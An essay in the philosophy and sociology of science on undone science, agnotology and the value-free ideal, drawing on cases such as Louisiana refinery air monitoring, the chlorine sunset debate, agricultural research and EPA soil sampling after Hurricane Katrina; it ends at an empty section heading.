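# Undone science, agnotology, and how the choice of research questions shapes the evidence

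## The value-free ideal and the study of ignorance

Scientists can study only a small part of what there is to study. Agenda choice means deciding which questions people research, who does the research and with what resources. Governments, companies, charities and researchers all make such decisions, which together determine the available evidence, meaning the data and published findings that exist at a given time. Two bodies of scholarship examine the questions left unstudied. Work on *undone science* deals with research that social movements or affected communities want and do not get. *Agnotology* is the study of how ignorance arises and how people maintain it, sometimes on purpose. Both bear on the *value-free ideal*, an older philosophical doctrine that social and ethical values may guide the choice of questions but should not affect whether scientists accept the results.

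In Louisiana, people who live next to refineries and chemical plants suspect that the emissions make them seriously ill, and there is little research that they find credible. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes residents' attempts to collect some of the missing data. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators sample the air for twenty-four hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's limits for individual chemicals are averages over eight hours or a year. Residents were worried about the bursts of benzene and other chemicals that escape when a plant flares gas or has an accident. A burst of a few minutes barely changes a yearly average, and it may well fall on one of the five days between samples.

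The residents used "buckets", cheap devices that collect a sample of air over a few minutes, based on a 1994 design by a California engineering firm. In 2001 activists announced that a sample from near the Orion refinery in New Sarpy showed benzene at 29 times the legal limit. An official at the state's environmental agency objected to such claims because the legal standard was based on averages, which can't be compared with a sample taken over a few minutes. He was right about compliance, but the residents wanted to know whether the peaks were hurting them. Shell Chemical began an extensive monitoring programme in Norco, where residents had recorded very high concentrations, but it was also designed to measure long-term averages.

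### What the value-free ideal permits

The scientists in this story may all be honest and careful. If every twenty-four-hour sample is accurate and every comparison with the legal limit is correct, a defender of the value-free ideal would find no fault with the science.

Philosophers now mostly argue about the version of the ideal that Heather Douglas drew in 2009 from the history of twentieth-century philosophy of science, and Kevin Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* starts from it. On Douglas's formulation, the value judgments scientists make within the research process, when they evaluate and accept results, should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". Because this is a norm, evidence that real scientists fall short of it does not refute it. It excludes only social and ethical values, such as public health or justice, and allows "epistemic"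 ones such as explanatory power and scope. It also applies only to the inside of science. As Elliott explains, values can legitimately help to decide which hypotheses scientists investigate, but should not influence the judgment of whether a hypothesis is justified.

That permission is older than the ideal. In *Values in Science*, Douglas finds it in the work of the sociologist Max Weber, who held that values help scientists focus on what is significant. The ideal took shape in the 1950s, in a dispute about how much evidence is enough. C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence suffices, and this judgment depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, if a disease is usually fatal and has no treatment, doctors can reasonably adopt a new drug on less evidence than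 they would want for a mild complaint. Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and should just assign them probabilities. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that whoever assigns a probability must still decide that it has enough support. Isaac Levi argued instead that shared canons of inference, such as simplicity and explanatory power, are enough to bridge the gap between evidence and hypothesis without considering social consequences. His argument grew into the value-free ideal. Agenda choice was never part of the dispute, and according to Douglas, philosophers of science never contested that scientists' interests and concerns direct their attention.

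Some philosophers go further and hold that values in agenda choice leave the objectivity of science intact. Elliott and Daniel McKaughan (2009) discuss statements of this view by Stéphanie Ruphy and Mauro Dorato. In *Epistemic and non-Epistemic Values in Science*, Dorato (2004) distinguishes four roles of values in science, one of which is to guide the practical application of scientific knowledge. Once these roles are separated, it is natural to think that a value can be active in one and absent from another. Suppose a company pays for a trial because it hopes to sell the drug. That hope explains why the trial exists, but whether the data support the claim that the drug works depends on the data and the methods, not on the company's hope. Philosophers use the term "evidential relation" for how strongly a fixed body of evidence supports a given hypothesis.

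This seems hard to dispute when the body of evidence is *fixed*. Elliott and McKaughan reply that values also influence scientists' choices of which data to collect and which rival theories to propose, and so how well supported a theory looks.

Elliott reports that most specialists no longer think the ideal is tenable in Douglas's form. Several philosophers have recently defended revised versions, and Elliott, in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, grants that some formulation might survive. The ideal's claim that the choice of questions is harmless might hold even if the ideal fails, because most of the arguments in Elliott's survey concern what happens inside research: how scientists fill the gap between data and conclusions, define loaded concepts such as well-being, and weigh one kind of error against another. A critic can accept all of those arguments and still accept the claim about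 questions. Wendy Parker, in *An intermediate approach to value management*, wants research to respond to social values where there is good reason for it, and would do this by carefully formulating the problem before the investigation starts. She thinks some people on both sides of the debate could accept this approach.

### Undone science

The sociologist David Hess set out the idea of undone science in 2007. He meant missing knowledge that a social movement could have used against an industrial or political elite whose policies, in the movement's view, did not benefit society broadly. Frickel and colleagues, including Hess, define undone science as areas of research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or other civil society organizations identify as having potentially broad social benefit. Under this definition, neglected research counts as undone science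 only if an organized group has identified it as worth doing.

Bell (2021), in *Symposium*, quotes a narrower definition of undone science that Hess gave later. It covers cases in which opponents of a dominant policy or technology try to document its risks and uncertainties but find that the research does not exist or is badly underfunded. The broader definition is more useful because the narrower one, read strictly, might exclude missing research into safer substitutes for a product, which is one of the central examples in the 2010 paper.

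Hess explains undone science in economic and political terms. Elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, and research is growing more complex and expensive, so knowledge production tends to rest on the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. Frickel and colleagues add that this is only a tendency, because funders differ, elites quarrel among themselves, scientists have some autonomy, and researchers can complete some projects without outside money. Other scientists may still stigmatize the findings of completed projects and think less of the researchers who produced them.

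The 2010 paper supports all this with four studies, based mainly on interviews and the authors' own observation of the groups involved. Three of the four concern health and the environment, where campaigners often find that research on industrial pollutants is missing, and the authors say they cannot settle whether their findings generalize to other fields. The studies show that undone science exists and describe it in detail, but they don't measure how common it is.

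Bell points out that feminist scholars and activists were exploring the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, before it had its present name, and criticizes later writers on undone science for ignoring them. Her research is on DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Before it went on sale in 1941, American scientists, physicians, regulators and manufacturers set aside warnings that it was dangerous to women. Exposure before birth turned out to cause infertility and cancers of the reproductive tract. From the 1970s, "DES daughters" and their mothers campaigned about these harms, and by the 1990s their movement had helped direct a new research agenda.

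### Agnotology

The linguist Iain Boal coined the word "agnotology" from Greek roots in 1992 for Robert Proctor, a historian of science who wanted a name for the study of ignorance as something with a history. In *Agnotology*, a collection of essays that grew out of two workshops, Proctor and Schiebinger (2008) describe the field as the study of "ignorance making, the lost and forgotten". It is much broader than undone science because it includes secrets, forgotten skills and false beliefs, whether or not anyone has asked for the missing knowledge.

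In the opening chapter, Proctor sorts ignorance by how it arises. One kind is a *native state*, the condition of a child or a young science before learning begins. Scientists like this kind because it gives them questions to pursue in grant applications, and each answer raises new ones.

Other ignorance is a *lost realm*, the result of *selective choice*, because looking at one thing means neglecting another. Proctor takes his example from his co-editor, Londa Schiebinger. European governments and trading companies brought the potato and quinine home from their colonies, but not knowledge of the peacock flower, which the naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian had by 1710 described as a means of abortion. Governments wanted larger populations, and ways to prevent births were a low priority. Proctor says that perhaps nobody ever decided to ignore the knowledge. This by-product of looking elsewhere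 later got a more convenient name, selective ignorance.

Proctor argues that research not done at one time is sometimes lost for good. He therefore rejects the comparison of science to mowing a lawn, where one can start anywhere and the lawn ends up looking much the same. If that comparison held, selective ignorance would not matter much in the long run. His most vivid example is the burning of the Mayan royal libraries at Mani in 1562, which is quite different from a question nobody asked. The Louisiana case suggests, though, that his point also applies to unasked questions. Researchers could begin a study of benzene peaks tomorrow, but they could not recover measurements for the days in 2001 when no one took a bucket sample of the air.

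Ignorance can also be a *strategic ploy* that people engineer and maintain. This is manufactured ignorance in the strict sense. Proctor's chief example is the tobacco industry's long effort to keep the harms of smoking in doubt. His chapter in *Agnotology* also covers plain secrecy. During the Second World War, researchers discovered magnetic stripes on the sea floor. The stripes helped navies find submarines, and the military kept them classified until the 1950s. Proctor thinks geologists could have accepted continental drift years earlier if they had known about the stripes.

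Some deliberate ignorance is worth having, and Proctor calls it *virtuous ignorance*. Examples include privacy and the ignorance of jurors. Most archaeology journals refuse to publish artefacts without an acceptable record of where they came from, because publication raises an object's value and so encourages looting. Archaeologists who excavate sites tend to defend this rule strictly, while those who decipher inscriptions tend to be more tolerant, since a translation may depend on a piece in a private collection. Unlike Proctor's other labels, which describe the causes of ignorance, "virtuous" is a value judgement, and people who do different work may disagree about it.

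### One gap, two descriptions

Sociologists have their own terms for ignorance, which depend on what people think about the things they do not know. In *Three fragments from a sociologist's notebooks*, Robert Merton (1987) used *specified ignorance* for cases in which scientists recognize an unknown, mark out its limits and see that it needs explaining. The term reflects the idea that stating exactly what one does not know is a first step towards knowing it, since a question must be asked before it can be answered. Harriet Zuckerman had already observed in 1978 that scientists may go no further than this step, because their theoretical commitments can lead them to class some specified ignorance as not worth studying.

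The sociologist Matthias Gross built this judgment of worth into his terms. In *The unknown in process*, Gross (2007) complained that writers use words for the unknown in different and sometimes opposite senses, and arrange them in branching schemes without asking how the branches connect. In his usage, as Frickel and colleagues report it, *nonknowledge* is a known unknown that people consider worth pursuing. *Negative knowledge* is knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing (the term does not refer to negative results). *Nescience* is an unknown unknown, which people become aware of only when something surprises them.

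Nonknowledge and negative knowledge differ only in how someone judges their worth, so two groups can apply different terms to the same gap. Frickel and colleagues say that in undone science generally, a social movement may see nonknowledge where some research communities and elites see negative knowledge. Their material on chlorine illustrates this well.

Around 1990, some environmental and health advocates began to argue that the chemical industry should give up most major uses of chlorine. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US–Canadian advisory body, took up this "chlorine sunset". They reasoned that so many chlorinated compounds, including DDT and PCBs, had proved toxic and persistent that governments should presume the whole class dangerous. Such a policy would require substitutes, but industry had systematically developed chlorine chemistry over the previous century,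 and nobody had put anything like the same effort into alternatives. The advocates saw this gap as clear nonknowledge that urgently needed to be addressed. Industry regarded chlorine as technically and economically inevitable, so it saw research into alternatives as pointless. One industry supporter called the proposal a veiled attempt to return to a "pre-industrial Eden".

The two sides disagreed little about whether the research was possible. Jeff Howard did the fieldwork, interviewing 27 people in and around the controversy. One informant at the Commission, who did *not* support the sunset, told him that the world could perfectly well live without chlorine but would not do so because it was, in a way, captive to its past. According to the paper, the research lacked money and a sizable body of chemists committed to it. The Commission and Greenpeace stopped promoting the sunset in the mid-1990s.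 A 2001 treaty required governments to phase out twelve chlorinated pollutants, but the negotiators chose each one on its own record and did not act against chlorinated chemicals as a class.

### When an unasked question is a gap

An obvious objection is that unasked questions are endless. Proctor himself says that inquiry must leave out almost everything, and he cites Karl Popper's remark that knowledge is finite and ignorance infinite. If every missing study counts as a gap, then every research agenda in history is at fault, and the criticism means nothing. Anyone who complains about a gap needs a way to distinguish it from all the things that nobody has studied and nobody needs to study.

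Jennifer Croissant's article *Agnotology*, which shares its main title with Proctor and Schiebinger's book, proposes several properties for comparing cases of ignorance, including how chronic it is, its scale and whether anyone intended it. These properties help researchers describe an absence of knowledge once someone has picked it out, but not decide which absences to pick.

One way to decide what counts as a gap is to use the definition of undone science, under which a question is a gap when some group identifies a need for it. Researchers can check whether a group has done so, but the result depends on who is organized and who feels entitled to speak. For her part of the 2010 paper, Sahra Gibbon held more than 45 interviews and five focus groups at a leading British breast cancer charity. Breast cancer has inspired an enormous amount of activism, but environmental causes of the disease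 remain on the margins of research. Very few of the women at the charity saw it as their role to influence what scientists studied. One said that laypeople could not make a significant contribution to that choice, and others spoke of not wanting to step on the scientists' toes. In the United States, some campaigners do press for research on environmental causes. If a gap exists only where someone voices a demand, the same missing study is a gap for the American campaigners but not for most of these British fundraisers, which cannot be right. A group can also demand research that would turn out to be useless, and the definition would still count its absence as a gap.

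A second answer is to look for a comparable question that scientists do study. Howard found that undone science in the chlorine dispute came in pairs with science that somebody did or would do, with the systematic development of chlorine chemicals on one side and of alternatives on the other. Bell notes that where research on a product's risks is missing, there is often much more industry-funded research supporting its safety and efficacy. This kind of comparison does not depend on anyone having protested. By this test, the environmental causes of breast cancer count as undone science in Britain as readily as in America, because the genetic causes get so much attention. The difficulty is deciding which questions are comparable. Two questions may look alike but differ greatly in cost or in the chance of an answer, in which case an unequal division of effort is sensible.

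In the extreme case, nobody can do the missing research. North American regulators restricted chlorinated chemicals one at a time, after harm was proven. Supporters of phasing out the whole class pointed out that there were tens, perhaps hundreds, of thousands of chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products, and that no government had the money or the technical means to assess them all. Frickel and colleagues call this *undoable science*, and it would be odd to blame toxicologists for not doing it.

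But one can criticize the policy, and this suggests a third answer, that a question is a gap when a decision depends on it. A regulator who controls chemicals one by one acts as though somebody will find the dangerous ones in time. An agency that treats an acceptable average as a sign of safe air acts as though short peaks do no harm. Both decisions assume an answer that nobody has, whether or not any campaigner has noticed. Of the three answers, this one best explains why a gap matters. But almost any decision depends on many unknowns, so it has to be narrowed, presumably to those where a different answer would change the decision and a mistake would have serious consequences. Judging which consequences are serious brings social and ethical values back in. This answer also misses some gaps. Research on alternatives to chlorine might have created options that no regulator was then considering,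 and a list of questions based on existing decisions would have left it out.

It seems best to treat the three answers as separate pieces of evidence that a gap deserves attention. All three support the question about benzene peaks: the residents asked it, regulators and companies study the long-term averages, and judgments about whether the air is safe depend on the answer. Few unasked questions have that much support, so the objection that unasked questions are endless does not make the idea of a gap empty. The objection still means that anyone who calls something a gap has judged whose needs count, which comparisons are fair or which decisions are important, and should state that judgment.

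## How institutions leave questions unstudied without intending to

Many of the decisions that leave a question unstudied do so as a side effect. An official who sets how long an air sample should run, or a scientist who chooses which animals to work with, can exclude some other question without meaning to. The four studies in Frickel and colleagues' 2010 paper, together with later work on New Orleans, show who made several such decisions and what was lost.

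### Who pays

Hess's argument about elites depends on research being expensive, because groups with no budget must then find a funder who wants the answer. A chemical company that funds research on its own products may have no opinion about the research its neighbours want.

Frickel and colleagues point to historical work on how military and industrial money shaped whole disciplines, so that some subfields grew while others declined. They also note that since the 1980s universities have relied more on private funding and put more weight on economic competitiveness. These changes should strengthen the tendency Hess describes, since private funders usually want results they can use or sell.

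Hess says in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, a summary of his own research, that as industry has gained influence over science, patients, users and social movements have also begun to scrutinize science more, and scientists and regulators have become more responsive to them. He calls this "epistemic modernization" and describes it as countervailing "but not necessarily counterbalancing". Some scientists work with advocacy groups to identify undone research and get it done.

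Hess does not say how large either trend is, which makes his account hard to test, because the tendency can explain research that favours a powerful industry and the exceptions can explain research that goes against it. Money from ordinary people doesn't guarantee a different agenda. The British breast cancer charity in the 2010 paper depended heavily on public donations, which its supporters raised largely for genetic research. A proper test of Hess's account would compare many topics, some useful to elites and some not, and allow for differences in cost and chance of success. None of the four studies does this or follows a funder choosing between proposals, so the argument about funding has the least direct evidence behind it.

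### What a regulator has to prove

Regulators' rules determine what someone has to prove before a government acts, and therefore what research is needed. American and Canadian regulators assessed chemicals one at a time, an approach Howard calls the *risk paradigm*, and the public had to prove harm. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission wanted a *precautionary paradigm*, in which companies would have to justify any chlorinated chemical they wanted to keep.

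Howard found that under each set of rules, some research has a sponsor and some does not. Under the risk paradigm, officials investigate suspicious chemicals as they come up, but nobody searches systematically for dangerous ones. Industry leaves alternatives to chlorine to any agency or organization that might want to develop them.

Under the precautionary paradigm, companies would be responsible for the alternatives. A company that wanted to keep a chlorinated chemical would also have to show that the chemical had no substitute and posed no significant hazard. Howard expects companies to be able to afford this, because they would make the case for only a few chemicals and would profit from each success. But the advocates had not said how safe a chemical would have to be, and the number of chemicals worth defending depends on that standard. Some useful chemicals might also earn too little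 for any company to defend them, in which case the precautionary rules would leave research undone too.

Defenders of the existing rules had a reasonable scientific objection. Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry body, said that knowing what a product will do in the environment requires looking at its physical and chemical characteristics. Chlorinated compounds do differ from one another, but the Commission answered that factories produce them in mixtures, together with compounds already known to be toxic, and that nobody can precisely predict or control what is in the mixture. Officials can't judge each compound separately without knowing which compounds are present.

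Here the missing research becomes undoable science. If there are 50,000 chlorinated substances, which is within the range the campaigners gave, an agency that assessed 100 a year (a figure chosen only for illustration) would need 500 years to assess them all. Studying how the substances act in pairs would mean testing about 1.25 billion pairs. Faster methods would help, but they would have to be several orders of magnitude faster.

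Frickel and colleagues conclude that campaigners who demand more toxicology on a particular chemical tacitly accept that regulators should decide chemical by chemical. Each new study may be worthwhile, but demanding it supports a system that can never test most of the chemicals it covers. So campaigners who believe the research can't be done have reason to argue about the burden of proof instead of the research budget.

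### How the air standards helped and hindered residents

The averaging periods in Louisiana's air standards gave officials a reason to dismiss the residents' bucket samples, but other parts of the same standards made the samples harder to dismiss.

Gwen Ottinger, who has a background in engineering, studied this while volunteering with environmental groups in California and Louisiana. Between 2001 and 2003 she spent ten hours a week helping them choose monitoring methods and interpret the results. She also interviewed thirteen people in California and more than forty in Louisiana, including regulators and representatives of the petrochemical industry.

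Regulators normally collect air in stainless steel canisters, and laboratories analyse it by a federally specified method. The activists collected air in buckets but had it analysed by the same method, so anyone could compare the concentrations in the two kinds of sample. A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) laboratory had also run quality tests on the bucket early in its development, so the activists could refute critics who suggested that a chemical in a sample had come from the device. The activists described the bucket as "EPA-approved", and a Shell engineer repeated that description when he presented the company's monitoring programme to residents of Norco.

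Those involved agreed about the chemistry but not about what the measurements meant. When bucket samples led to more monitoring, regulators and companies mostly used it to confirm the result, find the source and repair what they took to be an isolated fault. They usually did not ask whether normal operation, including regular flaring and unplanned releases, threatened health. The rules made nobody responsible for asking that question, since an inspector has to decide only whether a plant meets standards based on averages.

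Long-term averages may be the right measure for some of these illnesses, and Ottinger's study does not show otherwise. She objects that the standard settles the matter before anyone has compared the two measures. Only Louisiana and North Carolina had standards limiting the outdoor concentration of individual chemicals of this kind, so residents of most other states had no official figure to compare their samples with.

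The choice of instrument narrows the question further. Northern Public Radio's *Grassroots air monitoring helps people track pollution in their own backyards* (2026) follows Cynthia Robertson, who runs an environmental group in Sulphur, Louisiana, among more than a dozen industrial plants. In 2021 she began using sensors that cost about $300 each and posted the readings on Facebook every morning. People with lung disease checked them before gardening. These sensors measure particles such as soot, but many of the residents' worries are about carcinogenic chemicals. In 2022 a federal grant paid for a pair of more capable stations, at roughly $55,000 each. Without the grant, a group could collect accurate data about soot for years and learn little about the carcinogens.

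### What counts as success in farming

In agriculture, the decision is often about what to measure. Elliott (2012), in *Selective Ignorance and Agricultural Research*, builds on Proctor's idea of selective choice and argues that many kinds of research decision besides the choice of topic can create ignorance. His central example is the IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science that involved over 400 scientists and ran from 2003 to 2008 (Scoones, 2009, *The politics of global assessments*).

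Mapping Ignorance's *Selective ignorance in science* (2013), a summary of Elliott's article, describes how agricultural researchers tend to ask how to get the largest output of a single crop, when they could instead ask how to reduce hunger and rural poverty with methods adapted to each place. The philosopher Hugh Lacey, on whom Elliott draws, connects the first question to an economic system that depends on constant growth and therefore favours high-yielding seeds grown in monoculture. Such farming uses large amounts of fertilizer, pesticide and water, and scientists know relatively little about its side effects.

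Suppose one field grows only maize and yields five tonnes a hectare. A second grows maize with beans and squash, and yields three tonnes of maize a hectare plus the other crops, with less fertilizer. A trial that records only maize per hectare ranks the first field higher. Every measurement may be correct, but the trial cannot show which field feeds a family better or leaves it less in debt. If breeders then use the same measure to choose next year's seeds, they will develop varieties that grow well alone, and the mixed field will fall further behind because they aren't breeding for it.

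The assessment in Elliott's example also discussed nontechnical remedies, such as redistributing land, creating safety nets for farmers and making markets more transparent. Nobody can test land reform on a research plot, so an institution that treats hunger as a problem for crop science will probably leave it out of its research. Researchers and institutions can also lose information after a study ends, because scientists tend to publish positive results and put aside negative or inconclusive ones.

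*Scientific Methodology as a Source of Ignorance* (2020) describes rural movements in Brazil and other poor countries that oppose genetically engineered crops and want agroecology (farming based on ecological relationships) to have a central place in food policy. These movements are linked to the international network La Via Campesina. Research on agroecology that they want and do not get would therefore count as undone science even under the strict definition.

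However, Elliott's main source, the IAASTD, is open to dispute. A World Bank review rated its outcome moderately unsatisfactory. The reviewers thought it had produced too little new knowledge for the money, had sent conflicting messages, and had underestimated what new technologies might do over fifty years. They accepted that the material in its reports pointed towards a mixture of research strategies, but found its overall message restrictive.

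This objection affects one part of Elliott's argument more than the other. A measure of single-crop yield leaves out diet, debt and soil, whether or not the assessment was any good. But the claim that agricultural research has neglected local methods that would have worked requires evidence about how researchers spent their funding and what those methods could have achieved. The assessment is weaker support for this claim, especially if it undervalued the technologies it compared.

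### Studies that scientists avoid

Joanna Kempner and her colleagues asked scientists about research they had decided not to do, and about "forbidden knowledge", meaning work that scientists avoid because they think it taboo, too contentious or politically sensitive. In 2002 and 2003 the team carried out ten pilot interviews and then 41 full ones by telephone, with researchers at prestigious American universities in fields including neuroscience, microbiology, sociology, and drug and alcohol research.

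Some limits were formal. Governments restrict work on cloning and on the psychological effects of drugs such as heroin, and in 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar in California called for a pause in certain kinds of genetic engineering. But the interviewees spoke more often about unwritten limits, which they discovered when they or a colleague crossed one. When activists or others attacked a piece of research, the story spread through the field as a warning, and other scientists changed their plans even though no one had contacted them.

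People who worked with animals talked about razor blades in envelopes and activists waiting outside colleagues' homes. One avoided primates and worked only with mice, fruit flies and similar animals because he wanted to "lunatic-proof" his life as much as possible. Another would not speak until the interviewer had proved her university affiliation, in case she was gathering information for an animal rights group.

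Less violent pressure had similar effects. Alcohol researchers wanted to test teaching alcoholics to drink in moderation. They said Alcoholics Anonymous had so successfully defined treatment as lifelong abstinence that a trial of anything else had become taboo. Several researchers were also very reluctant to study the health benefits of giving out clean needles or free condoms, because groups opposed to those programmes might start a controversy.

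The animal rights campaigners intended to stop some experiments. The alcohol case is closer to an accident, because a campaign about how to treat alcoholism also discouraged research into whether the treatment was the best one. In both cases, scientists dropped the work to avoid trouble and usually did not want to keep the answer unknown.

Unlike the other causes, fear leaves almost no record, because a funder's files include the proposals it rejected but not the ones scientists never wrote. Fear can therefore change a field's agenda even when its funding hardly changes. Frickel and colleagues see some promise in this, since the same methods could give influence to groups that science normally excludes, but they are troubled that scientists make these decisions in private and in response to intimidation.

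Kempner's study complicates Hess's account of elites, because a fairly small group that controls no budget can keep research from happening. The study doesn't show how often this occurs, since she chose the fields to find a range of experiences, not to estimate how common they were. It also relies on scientists' accounts of their own motives, and a scientist who dropped a project for several reasons may remember the threat best.

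### What the EPA tested for in New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina and the failure of the city's levees flooded about 80 per cent of New Orleans in August 2005. Some neighbourhoods were under water for up to six weeks. The water carried sediment from lakes and canals, and picked up whatever was in the city's petrol stations, dry cleaners, garages and garden sheds. Returning residents wanted to know whether their own houses and streets were safe.

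Soon after the storm, the Social Science Research Council published an essay by Scott Frickel, who was then teaching at Tulane University in New Orleans. He warned that environmental tests find only what they are designed to find. A test calibrated for parts per million will miss contaminants at parts per billion, and samples taken near a lake's shore won't show contaminants that have moved into deeper water. An early round of water tests found no benzene, although oil was visibly floating on the flood. Hugh Kaufman, an EPA analyst, said this result meant the sampling was bogus, and that he didn't know whether the cause was incompetence or malice.

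Frickel's larger point was that separate laws, offices and scientific specialties deal with air, soil and water, but contaminants move between them. The state's environmental agency planned to burn debris from the storm, including buildings with lead paint and asbestos, which would turn a problem for soil and waste officials into one for air officials. Frickel called this "institutionalized ignorance".

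Frickel and Vincent (2007) argue in *Hurricane Katrina, contamination, and the unintended organization of ignorance* that scientific disciplines and regulatory agencies encourage ways of producing knowledge that take little account of ecological and historical context. They argue that this leaves much potential knowledge "undone", even if nobody intends it.

These were arguments about what the tests might miss. In *Mapping knowledge investments in the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Frickel, Campanella and Vincent (2009) examined where the EPA had sampled and what it had looked for. The agency led a year-long effort with a dozen other organizations. They took about 1,800 soil and sediment samples in four parishes and ran more than 400,000 analyses. Just over half of the sampling points (952) were in Orleans Parish, which is the city of New Orleans. The main sampling there had four phases.

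| Phase | Dates | Area | Samples | Substances on the test list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11 September to 14 October 2005 | Across the city | 239 | 194 |
| II | 29 October to 6 November 2005 | Lower Ninth Ward | 26 | 194 |
| III | 16 to 22 February 2006 | 32 "hot spots" | 256 | 3 |
| IV | 6 April to 6 May 2006 | Eastern New Orleans | 444 | 128 |

Summary reports said that the EPA had tested for 200 substances, but the agency never tested any one sample from the city for all of them. In the third phase, it went back to places where it had already found high levels of arsenic, lead or benzo(a)pyrene (a carcinogen that forms when organic material burns incompletely). It tested only for those three, and never for all three in the same sample. Over the year, the agency learned less and less from each sample. Retesting these places was a sensible way to find out how far known contamination had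 spread, but it could not reveal anything that the first tests had missed.

The EPA had defined its task as assessing sediment in residential areas, so it largely left out the parts of the city that had not flooded, as well as industrial and commercial land inside the flood zone. In the fourth phase, which also covered part of a neighbouring parish, teams visited 1,676 random points and took samples at 586. They skipped the others because there was less than half a centimetre of sediment or the point was on commercial or industrial land. But residents were asking about their neighbourhoods as a whole, and contamination from a nearby industrial site could matter to them whether or not the flood had left sediment there.

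The study also compared the sampling points with census data on race and income. The sampling favoured poorer and less white areas, which was unexpected because earlier research had found that the EPA often served poor and minority neighbourhoods worse, for example in choosing which waste sites to clean up. There was one sampling point for every 4.7 flooded blocks where at least 80 per cent of residents were Black, and one for every 14.1 where fewer than 20 per cent were. The poorest fifth of areas had nearly 45 per cent of the points and the richest fifth had under 10 per cent.

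The difference in sampling looks larger when counted by block than by resident. Nearly 65 per cent of flooded residents lived on the mostly Black blocks and about 13 per cent on the mostly white ones. The study's figures work out at roughly one sampling point for every 360 residents on the mostly Black blocks and one for every 630 on the mostly white ones. The mostly Black blocks were still sampled more heavily per resident, but the ratio is less than two to one, compared with three to one when counting blocks.

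More samples did not necessarily mean more useful knowledge. Within the poor and mostly Black areas, a few neighbourhoods contained most of the sampling points, and the EPA had often returned to them because of old waste sites such as the former Agriculture Street Landfill. People who lived beside these sites mostly knew about them already. Residents of similar neighbourhoods without a well-known waste site got much less information. By 2008 people were returning fastest to the areas where the agency had sampled least, so most of them went home without direct evidence about contamination on their own blocks. Frickel and colleagues say they do not know whether the information, or its absence, affected anyone's decision to return.

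The missing tests might have found little. Reible (2007), an engineer, concluded in *Hurricane Katrina* that extensive sampling largely failed to confirm the serious contamination people had expected. He thought the fear of contamination distracted emergency managers from critical problems. Smaller independent studies broadly agreed with the EPA's findings. These results are good evidence about the sediment that teams sampled, but much weaker evidence about industrial land or about chemicals that were no longer on the test list by the spring.

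It also includes little about the air inside flooded houses. *Toxic and Contaminant Concerns Generated by Hurricane Katrina* reports very high mould counts in one home and describes mould as pervasive in the city. There were no standards to compare the counts with, so no federal agency had clear responsibility for indoor air. The EPA advised returning residents to wear respirators and strip out carpets and drywall, and the paper calls for more research on the risks. Officials in the Louisiana air dispute at least had a standard, although it left out the short peaks.

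### How far the cases reach

Almost all of these studies began with a gap that somebody had already noticed. Researchers can use such cases to trace how a gap arose, but not to tell how often the same decisions leave no gap. Governments also set standards for food and drinking water, and the measures used in many of those cases may be sound. Averaging periods, yield figures and test lists are ordinary parts of research, so their presence in every story of a neglected question is weak evidence that they usually cause neglect.

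Bell extends the evidence to reproductive medicine, which the 2010 paper did not cover. She discusses a study by Topçu of childbirth in France after 1968. As epidural pain relief became routine, common knowledge about giving birth without medication gradually disappeared. Doctors were not simply ignoring women, since feminists had generally supported pain relief and many of them criticized the natural childbirth movements as patriarchal. Another study, by Herbrand, concerns mitochondrial donation, a technique for avoiding certain inherited diseases, which the British Parliament approved in 2015. Herbrand argues that its supporters directed attention to some of the recognized uncertainties and obscured others. Bell also notes that scholars of ignorance have mostly studied North America and Europe, so their work leaves out most of the world's research institutions even when it covers more subjects.

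Hess has since applied the idea of undone science to nanotechnology and "smart cities", and in 2019 he and Lacee Satcher published an analysis of fifty environmental justice campaigns. Fifty cases are a much better sample than four. But the study is about the conditions under which campaigns succeed, so it includes only campaigns and can't reveal neglected questions that nobody organized around.

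Frickel has continued to look for knowledge that cities once had and lost. *On missing New Orleans* examines how people forgot about contaminants left by old industries, as well as the gaps in soil testing. *Hidden Maladies and Misplaced Remedies* describes factories that have become apartments, bakeries and preschools while residues remain in the ground. As businesses and residents come and go, people forget what used to be there. Frickel and Jim Elliott, a former colleague at Tulane, found something similar in Portland. New industrial firms there often built near the old sites but not on them, which spread the possible contamination, while the city still treated only the major original sites as suspect. According to *Scott Frickel*, a Brown University profile of his work, Portland has designated only 7 per cent of its industrial land as hazardous. Not all of the other 93 per cent is contaminated,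 but the official list is small compared with the land that might deserve investigation.

The New Orleans study is the best test of these because it counts sampling across the whole flood zone, including places where nobody had complained. It did not show the EPA neglecting poor and Black neighbourhoods, which is a problem for any simple version of the claim that institutions neglect the questions of people without power. The result fits better with the argument about routines, in which an agency looks for the substances it already tests for, in places it already suspects, whoever lives there. But the study covers one agency's response to one disaster, and it warns against reading too much into the pattern.

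Neglect is most clearly unintended where nobody had much to gain from the gap. The EPA had no obvious interest in leaving out mould, and the division between air, soil and water is much older than Katrina. Motives are harder to separate from routine in the industrial towns of Louisiana. Alexander (2026), in *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air*, reports that the state's monitors are often miles from the biggest polluters. In 2023 researchers from Johns Hopkins University drove a mobile laboratory through the industrial corridor and found cancer risks far above the EPA's figures in some areas. In a republished version of the same investigation, *Industry Groups Keep Louisiana Residents From Knowing What's in Their Air*, Alexander adds that the state does not monitor three of the chemicals behind most of the region's cancer risk. He says that none of this is an accident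 and that industry helped to keep residents uninformed. If he is right, officials may have left the original gap merely out of routine, and industry then had good reasons to keep it open.

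## How ignorance is produced on purpose

When nobody monitors a chemical, the gap in the data looks the same whether an official overlooked the chemical or a company lobbied against monitoring it. To show that someone wanted the gap, historians need evidence of intent, and for a few industries they have found it in private letters, memos and reports. These documents are the main evidence for manufactured ignorance, and some prove much more than others.

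### Asking for more research

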